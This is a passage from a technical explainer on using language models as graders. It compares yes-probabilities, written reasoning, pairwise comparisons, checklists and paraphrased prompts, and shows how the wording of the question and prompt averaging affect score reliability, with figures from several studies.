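Wang and colleagues also ran every test with and without a brief written explanation before the judgement. When the score was the mean rating, graders were more accurate without the explanation in 30 of 40 cases. For responses scored one at a time on RewardBench, leaving it out raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points with the mean rating and 1.4 with the most likely rating. GPT-4o gained only 0.6 points with the mean, so nearly all of the improvement came from the small models.

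Explaining first narrowed the rating distribution. With ratings rescaled from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's distribution on RewardBench was 0.039 after an explanation and 0.103 without one. Once a model has written "The response omits the storage time", it mostly has to pick a rating that fits that sentence, so the probabilities no longer reflect the other explanations it could have written.

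The same should happen to a yes-probability. Suppose a grader without reasoning gives the rice response 0.67. With reasoning, it might give 0.97 after writing a paragraph in praise of the freezing advice, and 0.04 after writing one about the missing storage time. Each score greatly overstates the grader's certainty, so the final token's probability is hardly more useful than the printed word. Averaging the probability over several pieces of reasoning recovers the information about uncertainty, but takes more compute.

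Reasoning can still be worth the extra computation, as it was for Zhang and colleagues' maths graders. Checking a maths solution takes several steps, whereas a model may be able to judge general quality from a single reading.

The quality of the reasoning matters as well. In *RocketEval*, Wei, Wen and colleagues (2025) had five open models print ratings directly, after writing their own analysis, or after being given one by GPT-4o. They measured how often the resulting preferences matched those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama 3 8B's preferences matched 48.2% of the time with no analysis, 49.2% with its own and 61.0% with GPT-4o's. For Qwen2 1.5B, the figures were 40.6%, 36.4% and 58.2%. These small models gained little or did worse with their own analysis, but both improved substantially with GPT-4o's.

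All the graders in these two tests date from 2024 or earlier, and none was trained to reason at length, as many current models are. A current model may write much better reasoning and still end with probabilities close to 0 or 1. Comparing its AUROC on the same labelled texts with reasoning on and off would show whether reasoning helps.

### When a comparison works better

Seeing both responses together can help a strong grader. In Wang and colleagues' test, GPT-4o was right on 88.0% of RewardBench pairs when it rated each response separately and 90.5% when it chose between them. Llama 3.1 8B did better with separate ratings, getting 79.3% of pairs right compared with 74.2% when it chose between them.

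Small models sometimes failed badly at comparisons when they gave no explanation. Prometheus 2's score on MT-Bench, for example, fell from 75.4% to 33.4%. Written reasoning therefore helped small models choose between two responses, although it hurt them when they rated responses.

A builder can also get a probability from a comparison by asking the model whether response A or response B is better, then dividing the probability of "A" by the combined probability of "A" and "B". The order of the responses can affect the answer, so Wang and colleagues ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

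The number of calls needed for pairwise comparison grows quickly with the number of responses. Scoring 22 responses separately takes 22 calls, but comparing every pair takes 231, or 462 if each pair is compared in both orders. The verdicts may also form a loop, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no ranking fits them all.

Comparisons suit a choice between two drafts or two versions of a chatbot, but not a filter that checks whether a single response is good enough to send. Some builders combine the methods by scoring every response with a yes-probability and comparing only the top few.

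### What the question asks

The content of the question can matter more than the format of the answer. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) scored individual steps of agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as putting a heated mug in a cabinet. They used 462 recorded attempts, each with at least one step that achieved a subgoal, such as heating the mug, and at least one that changed nothing.

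Their main grader was JEV, a decision model, meaning one built to answer typed questions with probabilities instead of generated text. JEV received the whole attempt and answered one of two questions about each step. One asked for the probability that the agent would complete the task after taking the step. The other was "Did the target action make a useful contribution toward completing the goal?"

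When asked about success, JEV gave an average of 0.63 to steps that achieved a subgoal and 0.58 to steps that changed nothing. When asked about contribution, it gave them 0.66 and 0.30. Within the same attempt, the average gap between the two kinds of step was 0.05 for the success question and 0.36 for the contribution question.

The first set of scores may be correct, because once a grader has seen how an attempt ends, the question about success has almost the same answer at every step. All six graders in the study showed a larger gap when asked about contribution instead of success. One of them was Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model with its reasoning turned off, whose scores came from the same yes-probability formula as the rice grader's.

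The choice of question also affected training. Liu, Zhu and colleagues used JEV's scores as extra rewards while training a small agent. The agent completed 82.9% of tasks when trained with the contribution scores, 69.3% with the success scores, and 72.8% with standard training without JEV.

The score also depended on which events the grader's input included. In one attempt, JEV gave the step of opening the microwave 0.20 when the input ended at that point, and 0.76 when it also showed the agent heating the mug and putting it away.

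The researchers used the same attempts to compare the yes-probability with a probability that the model writes as a number. In both versions, Qwen3.8-27B answered the question about contribution without reasoning. If four steps in an attempt achieved a subgoal, for example, the researchers counted how many of those steps were missing from the four highest-scored ones. The yes-probability missed 41.8% of such steps, and the written number missed 49.6%. For steps that changed nothing, which should have had the lowest scores, the miss rates were 51.3% and 80.8%.

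When asked "Is this a good response?", the model may give the rice response credit for its clear writing and correct freezing advice. The response's fault is that it leaves part of the user's question unanswered, so a better question is "Does this response answer every part of the user's question?" A builder who wants to know which part is missing can then ask about each part separately.

### Splitting the question into a checklist

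RocketEval, by Wei and colleagues, grades responses using yes-probabilities for checklist items. GPT-4o writes five to ten yes/no questions for each user request, and a small model answers each question about each response. The response's score is the average of the yes-probabilities or, where human labels exist, a weighted combination fitted to them. With the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 as the grader, the ranking of chat models had a correlation of 0.965 with human preferences. The ranking uses average scores over many requests, where random errors largely cancel out, so the high correlation doesn't mean that scores for single responses are as accurate.

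Two experiments explain RocketEval's design. In the first, Qwen2 1.5B answered each checklist question three times. Its answers conflicted on more than half of the questions, so a single printed answer would have been close to arbitrary for many of them. The second experiment put the questions in one conversation and set all earlier answers to yes, then to no. The more answers came before a question, the more often this switch changed the model's reply. RocketEval therefore asks each question separately.

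The remaining evidence on checklists comes from printed verdicts and is encouraging for narrow questions. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for software specifications, a single model judgement agreed with a human reviewer on 89.9% of criteria, about as often as two human reviewers agreed with each other (89.6%).

But counting yes answers can bring ties back. Zhou and Tan (*AutoChecklist*, 2026) had GPT-5 apply model-written checklists to 100 pairs of responses. The preferred response passed a larger share of the items in 75 pairs and a smaller share in 10, and the other 15 pairs tied. Averaging yes-probabilities would break most such ties, and their software includes RocketEval's scoring method as an option.

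A bad checklist item can cause more errors than a weak grader. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had Claude models grade security reports, some of which had known flaws. A report passed only if the answer to every item was yes. A checklist of six items written by a person passed 95.8% of the correct reports, while a checklist of twelve items written by a model passed 4.2%. Both checklists rejected every flawed report. Using a different Claude model as the grader changed these figures by only a few points. The model-written items often required things that the task did not, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access.

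A similar problem appeared in responses that people had already checked for made-up claims. One overall verdict passed 80.6% of the faithful responses and caught 88.1% of the unfaithful ones. Ten general items caught 95.0% of the unfaithful responses but passed only 41.2% of the faithful ones. One item, which forbade inferences beyond the source, failed about half of the question-answering responses that human annotators had judged faithful.

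Requiring a yes on every item makes such errors accumulate. If each of ten items wrongly fails 5% of good responses, and the errors are independent, only about 60% of good responses pass (0.95^10). Asgari and colleagues found that, with another model-written checklist for the security reports, allowing one no raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%.

A builder who uses yes-probabilities also has to choose between averaging the item scores and taking the lowest. The rice response's items scored 0.98 and 0.04, so its overall score would be 0.51 with the mean and 0.04 with the lowest. The mean suits items that each add some value, and the lowest score suits items that are all essential. Because one badly written item can give every response a low score when the lowest is used, the builder should first check how each item scores on responses that people consider good.

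The source of rubric items can matter more than their weights. In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 3.8 Max on RubricBench, a set of response pairs with human preferences. With human-reviewed items and equal weights, the model chose the preferred response in 79.1% of pairs. Giving less weight to uncertain verdicts raised that to 81.9%. With model-written items and equal weights, it fell to 53.8%, barely above guessing. Model-written items are not always this poor. On a second benchmark, ResearchQA, the same replacement lowered the score by only 2.6 points.

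Some texts don't need a checklist. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) had eight models judge each case ten times without a checklist, then added one only where the judgements conflicted. This made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of model and checklist type when the models compared two responses, but in none when they rated single responses.

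With yes-probabilities, a builder could try a similar rule that uses less computation, by asking one overall question first and using the checklist only for scores between, say, 0.1 and 0.9. A saturated grader would give few texts scores in that range, even among those it gets wrong, so the builder should also run the checklist on a random sample of the texts with extreme scores.

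## Measuring how much the wording of the question changes the score

The same question can be worded in many ways, and the rice response's score of 0.67 may partly reflect the wording. To measure this effect, a builder writes a paraphrase set, which is several wordings meant to ask the same thing, and scores the same texts with each of them.

### Building a paraphrase set

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, recommends fixing the grading standard first and then varying only things that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the order of the instructions or the role that the prompt gives the model. A wording that adds a criterion asks a different question, so it doesn't belong in the set. Applied to the rice grader, the rule gives these decisions:

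| Candidate wording | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does this response answer the user's question? | Keep | The original |
| Has the user's question been answered in this response? | Keep | Same question, different grammar |
| You check a chatbot's replies. Does the reply below answer what the user asked? | Keep | Adds a role and changes some words |
| Does this response answer every part of the user's question? | Drop | Sets a stricter standard |
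| Is this response helpful to the user? | Drop | Asks about another quality |
| Does this response fail to answer the user's question? | Drop | Yes now means a bad response |

Language models can draft rewordings of a question quickly, but a person has to check them. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write about 5,000 rewordings of test instructions, then checked them by hand and rejected about one in eight. Even valid rewordings could change performance a lot. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one Flan-T5 model's average performance by 28% and raised a larger one's by 46%. These were early models doing language exercises, so the size of the effect may differ for newer models or for grading.

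A program can catch the crudest errors in rewording a question. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, check that two wordings ask for the same set of answers, that yes means the same thing in both, that both use vocabulary from the right task, and that they aren't near-duplicates. An earlier version of their benchmark, which they withdrew, showed why the second check is needed. It included a reversed question, so a grader that answered both wordings correctly appeared to contradict itself. No such program can show that two wordings set the same standard, so Kishore advises having two experts confirm this before collecting any scores.

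Kishore suggests using six to ten wordings. With only a few, the builder can't tell whether the spread between them is typical. In Kishore's simulated example with four wordings, the estimated variance between wordings was 0.053, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.016 to 0.996. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) also warns that three wordings give an imprecise estimate.

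### Separating wording from noise

A grader that samples its answer can give different answers to the same prompt. If a builder tries two wordings once each and gets a yes and a no, either the wording or the random sampling could be responsible. Repeating a single wording measures only the sampling noise. The builder therefore needs to score every text under every wording at least twice.

A simple comparison exaggerates the effect of wording because it includes the noise between repeated runs. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) showed this by labelling identical prompts as different wordings, so that the true effect was zero. With two runs per prompt, the uncorrected measure was 0.041. A corrected version, which estimates the noise from disagreement between repeated runs and removes it, gave −0.005.

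The same problem arises when a builder estimates yes-probabilities by counting sampled answers. Sampling error makes the estimates differ even if the true yes-probability is the same under every wording. With *n* samples for each wording *j* and an estimated yes-probability $\hat p_j$, the variance due to wording is approximately

$$\text{variance due to wording} \approx \text{variance of the } \hat p_j - \text{mean of } \frac{\hat p_j(1-\hat p_j)}{n-1}$$

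The measured effect of wording can be slightly negative when the true effect is small. Reading the probability directly removes most of the noise. If repeated readings of the same wording differ by 0.01 and readings of different wordings differ by 0.15, wording accounts for nearly all of the variation.

Kishore separates wording changes that shift the scores from those that also change the order of the responses. Suppose one wording gives two responses 0.60 and 0.70, and a second gives them 0.50 and 0.60. The second wording lowers both scores but keeps their order, so the change matters only if the builder uses a fixed threshold or compares scores from different wordings. If a third wording gives them 0.72 and 0.66, the order has changed, which matters for ranking too.

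Lowering the temperature reduces noise in printed labels but can increase wording effects. Feng and colleagues had Qwen3.6-27B choose between pairs of responses under 48 wordings. When they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, the chance that two identical calls disagreed fell from 35% to 0.6%, while their corrected measure of wording effects rose from 0.011 to 0.054.

A simplified version of their explanation uses two wordings that give log-odds of 0.2 and −0.2 for the same text.

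| Temperature | Chance of printing yes, first wording | Chance of printing yes, second wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

At temperature 0, the grader looks perfectly repeatable and completely dependent on wording. The yes-probabilities, read at temperature 1, differ by only 0.10.

### Five wordings and five models

The largest set of yes/no results comes from Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They took existing grading prompts from six families, including dialogue quality, answer correctness and summary quality, and had Claude 3 Opus write four new versions of each. Five models then graded texts from 12 datasets with all five wordings. Not every family suits every dataset, so the study covered 33 combinations of dataset and grading task, or 825 counting each model and wording separately. The models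 ran at a temperature of almost zero, and the results are the labels and ratings they printed, not yes-probabilities.

Fleiss' kappa extends kappa, a measure of agreement, to more than two raters. Here, each wording counts as a rater. When the models graded 100 samples five times with an unchanged prompt, kappa was 0.89. For comparison, ten hired annotators rated 650 items using the reworded instructions, with at least three people per item, and their kappa was 0.80.

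The models agreed far less when the wording changed. In the table, each average covers the five models.

| What the grader judged | Answer format | Average kappa | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the reply interesting? | Yes/no | 0.39 | 0.15–0.55 |
| Is the reply good overall? | Yes/no | 0.26 | 0.16–0.41 |
| Is the reply specific? | Yes/no | 0.39 | 0.23–0.55 |
| Is the reply understandable? | Yes/no | 0.31 | 0.15–0.60 |
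| Correctness against a reference | 1–5 | 0.47 | 0.20–0.85 |
| Support from the evidence | 1–5 | 0.69 | 0.55–0.90 |
| General response quality | 1–10 | 0.28 | 0.20–0.42 |
| Same content as a reference | 1–5 | 0.39 | 0.23–0.54 |

The average of these eight tasks is 0.40, but the paper's headline result is a fall from 0.89 to 0.24. The 0.24 covers all the experiments and lies between the paper's overall figures of 0.21 for yes/no tasks and 0.28 for the others. It may be lower than 0.40 because it also counts disagreement between models, as the paper describes its chart of overall agreement as covering both models and prompts. The 0.40 measures agreement when one model receives different wordings, so it is more useful to someone who has already chosen a model.

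No model was stable on every question. GPT-oss-120B had the highest kappa on correctness, 0.85, and the lowest on whether a reply was interesting, 0.15. A model's stability on one question doesn't reliably predict its stability on another.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from wordings that weren't equivalent. For general quality, the original prompt listed helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail. One replacement listed coherence, informativeness and meeting the user's needs, while another listed accuracy and completeness. These are different questions by Kishore's rule. Even "Is the response understandable?" and "Is the response [...] clear and easy to comprehend?" may set different standards, because a clumsy sentence can be understandable without being easy to read. Subasic and colleagues asked three annotators to rate whether pairs of prompts required the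 same task, and the average rating was 76 out of 100.

Software for measuring similarity didn't identify the troublesome wordings. One common measure rated all the prompts as very similar, with scores of 0.92 to 0.95, and the correlation between similarity and agreement was only −0.11. On three datasets with human ratings, the original wording ranked third or fourth out of five in its correlation with those ratings, but the best wording's correlation was at most 0.02 higher. Two wordings can therefore match people about equally well overall while disagreeing about many individual texts.

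### When a new wording changes the ranking of systems

People often use graders to decide which of several chatbots is best. Subasic and colleagues had a fixed grader rank four models with each of the five wordings, using 100 samples per task.

| Task | Rank positions that changed between wordings | Rank correlation (Kendall's tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer correctness, SQuAD v2 | 43.3% | 0.18 |
| Summary quality, SummEval | 40.0% | 0.64 |
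| Dialogue, persona-based | 10.0% | 0.80 |
| Dialogue, Topical-Chat | 10.0% | 0.83 |
| Dialogue, DailyDialog | 0% | 1.00 |

On SQuAD v2, a set of reading questions, GPT-4o's rank ranged from first to third depending on the wording, and Qwen3.6-Plus's from first to fourth. On DailyDialog, the order was the same for every wording.

The ranking was least stable on correctness, even though graders agreed more about individual answers there than on general dialogue quality. This is probably because the systems' correctness scores were close together. Two changed verdicts can reverse the order of systems that get 81 and 80 answers right out of 100, but even a wording that changes ten verdicts probably won't reverse the order of systems that get 85 and 60. A wording that is equally strict with every system also doesn't change the order. The builder should therefore repeat the ranking with each wording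 before announcing a winner.

### Why a yes/no grader can look both stable and unstable

Subasic and colleagues report that on yes/no tasks, the original wording gave the same answer as the majority of the five wordings in 94.7% of cases. They conclude that using several wordings adds little on these tasks. However, kappa was lower for yes/no tasks than for ratings.

The most likely explanation is that the graders gave one answer most of the time. The invented results below compare the original wording's answers with the majority answers on 100 texts.

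| | Mostly yes | Evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 94 | 48 |
| Original yes, majority no | 2 | 2 |
| Original no, majority yes | 3 | 3 |
| Both no | 1 | 47 |
| Agreement | 95% | 95% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 93% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.26 | 0.90 |

Both columns have five disagreements, but in the first, six texts get a no from either the original wording or the majority, and only one gets a no from both. That is a serious weakness if the grader is meant to catch rare bad responses, and the 95% agreement rate doesn't show it.

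The 94.7% is also inflated because the original wording's answer is one of the five votes. If all five answers were coin flips, the original would still match the majority 69% of the time.

When most texts get the same answer, kappa can be low even if the raters usually agree, because it depends heavily on the few texts that get the other answer. Mizrahi and colleagues had a second person check some of their rewordings, most of which were valid. On one benchmark the two checkers agreed on 91.6% of them, but kappa was 0.49. The builder should report the share of yes answers along with percent agreement and kappa, and should include enough texts with the rarer answer to measure agreement on them.

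### How often verdicts change on a factual question

JudgeSense compares each grader with its own repeat runs. In the yes/no part, 25 graders judged 250 statements, half of them accurate. Each statement appeared under two of five wordings, which included "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" The graders also answered repeated prompts, and all but one grader ran at temperature 0.

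| Grader | Agreement, same wording | Agreement, different wording | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.992 | 0.980 | 0.012 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.000 | 0.956 | 0.044 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.884 | 0.114 |
| Magistral Small | 0.944 | 0.804 | 0.140 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, run through agent software | 0.910 | 0.900 | 0.010 |

The last row shows how noise can hide a wording effect. Haiku repeated its own answers less often in agent software, which doesn't let the user set the temperature. Its loss from rewording shrank from 0.044 to 0.010, even though its agreement across wordings also fell. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore exclude results when agreement on the same wording is below 0.90. The average loss on the remaining factuality results was 0.057.

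On the other tasks, the loss was 0.034 for choosing the more relevant passage, 0.045 for choosing the better response, and 0.181 for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. Converting the coherence ratings to high or low reduced that loss to 0.074. Much of the original difference came from the 1-to-5 scale having more labels for a rating to move between.

These results are much better than those in *Prompt Lottery*. On average, graders using different wordings agreed on about 91% of the factual statements. Since yes and no were roughly equally common, that corresponds to a kappa of about 0.8. The wordings were closer in meaning, and whether a statement is true is more definite than whether a reply is interesting. The rice question probably falls in between, because people may disagree about whether half an answer counts.

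*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) examined noise more closely. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared two good responses to each of 29 questions, 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for the same question. The order of the responses varied at random, so some of these differences may reflect a preference for the first response. At temperature 0, the rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

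Yagubyan then tried a second prompt on ten questions, with 20 runs for each grader and prompt. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Twenty cases are too few to estimate the rate reliably, and noise could explain one or two of the changes. The second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so it changed more than the wording.

### Whether the scoring method is to blame

*Flaw or Artifact?*, by Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), argues that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how researchers score the answers. They tested seven models with twelve prompts. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, they scored the open models from the probabilities of the answer options, and Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When another language model compared Gemma 2's written answers with the correct ones instead,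 the standard deviation fell to 0.005. The prompts also ranked the four open models more consistently, with the average rank correlation between prompts rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

This is good evidence that the models often gave the same answer in a different form. But Hua and colleagues varied the prompts for the models taking the test and kept the grading prompt fixed on each benchmark, so the result doesn't show that graders are insensitive to wording. Their grader was also given the correct answer, which made its task easier than judging whether a reply is interesting.

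One part of their argument does apply to graders, especially those that use yes-probabilities. Some of their prompts asked for a sentence such as "I have chosen option B", where the letter comes last. A program that reads the letters' probabilities at the start of such a reply gets nearly meaningless numbers. A yes-probability can fail in the same way if one wording leads the grader to begin with "The response" instead of "Yes". The builder can guard against this by keeping the line that asks for yes or no identical in every wording and comparing the option mass across wordings. Kishore would also vary the output format, but that is safer for printed ratings than for a score read at one position.

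Rewording a prompt can change the verdict even when every answer is readable. In JudgeSense, Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict on 4.8% of the factuality statements when the wording changed, though it gave a readable answer to every prompt and the same verdict whenever a prompt was repeated.

### Reporting the spread of yes-probabilities

All these grading studies counted printed verdicts or ratings, so their results can overstate or understate how far the underlying probability moved. With a threshold of 0.5, a fall in the probability of yes from 0.51 to 0.49 flips the label, while a much larger fall from 0.95 to 0.55 leaves it at yes.

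Temperature makes such counts harder still to interpret. Suppose a text has a yes-probability of *p* under one wording and *q* under another. If the grader samples its answers at temperature 1, the loss that JudgeSense measures, which is agreement on repeats minus agreement across wordings, has an expected value of

$$(p-q)^2$$

If rewording the question changes the probability of yes from 0.95 to 0.55 for one text and from 0.51 to 0.49 for another, the squared differences are 0.16 and 0.0004. At temperature 0, the first text gets a yes both times and the second changes from yes to no. Scoring yes as 1 and no as 0 makes the squared differences 0 and 1, so the text whose probability hardly changed looks like the only unstable one.

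Anyone with access to the yes-probabilities should therefore report how much each text's probability varies with the wording of the question. The table shows three invented responses scored under five wordings.

| Response | Yes-probabilities | Labels | Standard deviation | Range of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51, 0.49, 0.52, 0.48, 0.51 | 3 yes, 2 no | 0.016 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.95, 0.55, 0.88, 0.70, 0.62 | 5 yes | 0.170 | 2.74 |
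| C | 0.998, 0.970, 0.999, 0.990, 0.995 | 5 yes | 0.012 | 3.43 |

Response A is the only one with conflicting labels, because its score, though steady, is close to the threshold. Response B's score depends heavily on the wording. Response C looks as steady as A in probability, but its log-odds vary more than B's because its probability of no ranges from 0.001 to 0.03. Someone who accepts only responses above 0.98 would therefore reject C under one of the five wordings.

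For a whole dataset, the builder can report the median of the texts' standard deviations across wordings and the value that 90% of texts stay below, which shows whether a few texts account for most of the instability. The mean score under each wording shows which wordings are stricter, and the rank correlation between wordings shows how much they reorder the texts. The share of texts with scores on both sides of the threshold shows how many decisions depend on the wording. The spread between repeated runs of the same wording belongs in the same table, to show how much of the variation is noise.

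## Averaging the score over paraphrased prompts

If the rice response scores 0.58 under one wording and 0.81 under another, the builder usually has no good reason to prefer either number. Prompt averaging means scoring the response under every wording in the paraphrase set and taking the mean. The mean depends less on the choice of wording than a single score does, but it requires more model calls and still contains any error that all the wordings share.

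### Errors that cancel and errors that stay

Suppose a text has a value *v*, such as the average rating between 0 and 1 that many careful readers would give it. Its score under wording *j* is

$$s_j = v + b + e_j$$

The error *b* is the same under every wording, and $e_j$ is the extra error under wording *j*. If the grader scores confident prose too high, *b* is positive for a confident response under every wording. If one wording makes the grader score incomplete answers higher, only that wording's $e_j$ goes up.

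The mean of *k* scores is *v* + *b* plus the mean of the extra errors. Let σ² be the variance of a single score's total error across texts, and let ρ be the share of it that comes from *b*. If the extra errors are equally large on average and unrelated to *b* and to each other, ρ is also the correlation between the errors of any two wordings. Averaging leaves the shared part, ρσ², as it was and divides the rest by *k*, so the variance of the mean's error is

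$$\rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{k} = \sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right]$$

The table gives the standard deviation of the error, which is the square root of this variance, for σ = 0.20.

| Wordings | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.161 | 0.195 |
| 3 | 0.146 | 0.193 |
| 5 | 0.133 | 0.192 |
| 10 | 0.122 | 0.191 |
| No limit | 0.110 | 0.190 |

With ρ = 0.3, averaging over five wordings removes about a third of the error, and adding five more removes very little. With ρ = 0.9, averaging is hardly worth the extra model calls.

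The spread between wordings isn't enough to estimate ρ, because it reflects only the errors that differ from one wording to another. A small spread could mean that the scores are accurate, or that every wording produces the same large error. Distinguishing these cases requires labelled texts.

Averaging over more wordings does not remove a bias that all of them share. Kishore shows this with simulated ratings that have a built-in preference for long responses. The average over four wordings and three models had a correlation of 0.88 with the simulated human ratings and passed the usual checks of agreement. Yet for each standard deviation of extra length, the average rose by 0.23 points more than the human ratings did, on a scale from 0 to 5.

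The builder can sometimes vary the cause of an error that all the wordings share. If every wording offers "A" for true and "B" for false, a preference for the letter A raises every score. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) assigns the letters at random, so the preference averages out over the dataset. Scoring each text under both assignments would also largely cancel the preference within each text. A bias towards yes under every wording needs a separate correction.

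### Mean, log-odds, median or vote

Suppose five wordings of a prompt give a text yes-probabilities of 0.92, 0.85, 0.60, 0.97 and 0.40. The table shows several ways to combine them, and its last column shows the result if the fifth wording wrongly gives 0.0001 instead of 0.40.

| Summary | Result | With 0.0001 in place of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the probabilities | 0.748 | 0.668 |
| Mean of the log-odds, converted back | 0.822 | 0.443 |
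| Median | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Votes for yes | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The plain mean is the best default. It equals the chance of getting a yes if the builder picks one of the wordings at random and samples one answer. A single wording can move it by at most 1/*k*, which is 0.2 here. It suits scores that the builder will report as probabilities or calibrate later.

The mean of the log-odds is more useful when small differences close to 0 or 1 matter. It also suits wordings that are strict in the sense that they reduce the odds of yes by the same factor for every text, which is plausible. For example, halving the odds lowers a score of 0.50 to 0.33 but a score of 0.98 only to 0.96, while in log-odds both fall by 0.69. But one extreme score can outweigh all the others, as in the last column. Limiting every probability to between 0.01 and 0.99 before averaging would raise the 0.443 there to 0.667.

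*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of combining the rating distributions of several models: ordinary averaging and log pooling, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities. With only two options and equal weights, log pooling is the same as averaging log-odds. When a trained network chose each model's weight, log pooling gave an average rank correlation with human ratings of 0.407, and ordinary averaging gave 0.383. With equal weights, however, log pooling did badly on translations rated from 1 to 5. The pooled ratings of six models had a correlation of 0.002 with the human ratings, compared with 0.141 for the best single model. Removing one weak model raised the pooled correlation only to 0.039.

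The median is a good choice if the builder suspects that a wording occasionally gives a bad score but can't predict on which texts. But it ignores most of the information in the scores. In the example, it would stay at 0.85 even if the 0.60 rose to 0.84.

Taking a majority vote across the wordings is mainly useful when an interface returns only the printed answer and not its probability. Five wordings allow only six results, from zero to five yes votes, so many texts will tie. A yes vote also counts the same whether the probability of yes is 0.51 or 0.99. If three wordings give 0.51 and two give 0.05, yes wins by three votes to two, although the mean probability is 0.33.

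These summaries can lead to different decisions about the same text. With a threshold of 0.8, the mean would reject the text in the example, but the median and the log-odds would accept it. The builder should choose the summary before looking at the results, and set a new threshold if the summary changes.

### What averaging did for printed ratings

Subasic and colleagues tested several ways of combining the ratings from their five wordings on three datasets with human ratings. Besides the average, they tried the most common rating and a consensus rule, which accepts a rating only if more than half of the wordings produced it. They also used the consensus rating where there was one and the average elsewhere. The table gives correlations with the human ratings. The figures for the original wording come from a separate comparison in the same paper.

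| Dataset | Original wording | Most common rating | Average | Consensus only | Consensus, otherwise average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPHELD | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Averaging beat the original wording on all three datasets, by 0.05 to 0.12. The most common rating beat it on only one.

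The consensus rule has the highest correlation on every dataset, and Subasic and colleagues conclude that it works best, but the comparison looks unequal. On tasks with rating scales, more than half of the wordings gave the same rating for only 58.7% of the items. The consensus rule leaves the other items unrated, so its correlation presumably covers only the items that were easier to agree on, while the average covers all of them.

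The last column is a fairer test because its rule rates every item and differs from plain averaging only where a consensus exists. The rule did better than averaging on one dataset and worse on two, with overlapping confidence intervals on all three. These results are not good evidence for replacing the average with the consensus rating.

The consensus rule has no effect on yes/no answers, because one answer always gets at least three of the five votes. A builder could still apply the idea by dropping texts whose yes-probabilities vary widely across the paraphrased prompts, but should then report the share of dropped texts alongside any accuracy figure.

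Subasic and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run a baseline with equal compute, such as five samples from a single wording. Part of the gain may therefore come from judging each item five times rather than from varying the wording.

### Paying for fewer calls

To make fewer model calls, Subasic and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict whether the first rating would match the consensus. The program uses the other wordings only when the classifier predicts a mismatch. They report that this takes about 1.99 calls per item instead of 5 and recovers 86% of the decisions from using all five wordings, compared with 44% for a single rating.

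The 1.99 is probably too low. They calculate it as

$$0.6942 \times 1 + 0.3058 \times 4.247 \approx 1.99$$

The 4.247 is the average number of calls if the program stops as soon as three ratings agree. The 0.6942 is the share of stable items that the classifier labels as stable, but the formula uses it as a share of all items. On tasks with rating scales, only 44% of items were stable. The classifier also wrongly skipped about 15% of the unstable ones. If the same 44% applies to the items it classifies, it skips 0.44 × 0.694 + 0.56 × 0.149, or about 39% of them. The average is then about 3 calls, so the saving is 40% instead of the reported 60%.

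A builder who only needs to compare the mean yes-probability with a threshold can skip some calls without using a classifier or changing any decision. Every remaining score must be between 0 and 1, which limits the final mean. If the first three of five scores are 0.95, 0.93 and 0.97, their sum is 2.85, so the mean will be at least 0.57 whatever the other two are. With a threshold of 0.5, the program can stop there. For the text with scores of 0.92, 0.85, 0.60, 0.97 and 0.40, it could stop after the fourth. This doesn't help with ranking, which needs the mean itself.

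The layout of the prompt also affects how much computation is needed. A yes-probability needs almost no output, so nearly all the computation goes into reading the input. Suppose the user's message and the response take up 800 tokens and each of five versions of the question takes up 30. The five prompts contain 4,150 tokens in total. If every prompt starts with the same 800 tokens and ends with the question, software that stores the model's work on a shared beginning has to process only 950. A prompt that opens with "You check a chatbot's replies" can't reuse that stored work unless the builder moves the sentence to the end.

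### Sampling the same prompt again

Averaging repeated samples from one prompt can reduce only random noise, because every sample shares the error specific to that wording and the error common to all wordings. If the grader answers immediately, resampling its verdict only estimates the yes-probability, which the builder can already read directly.

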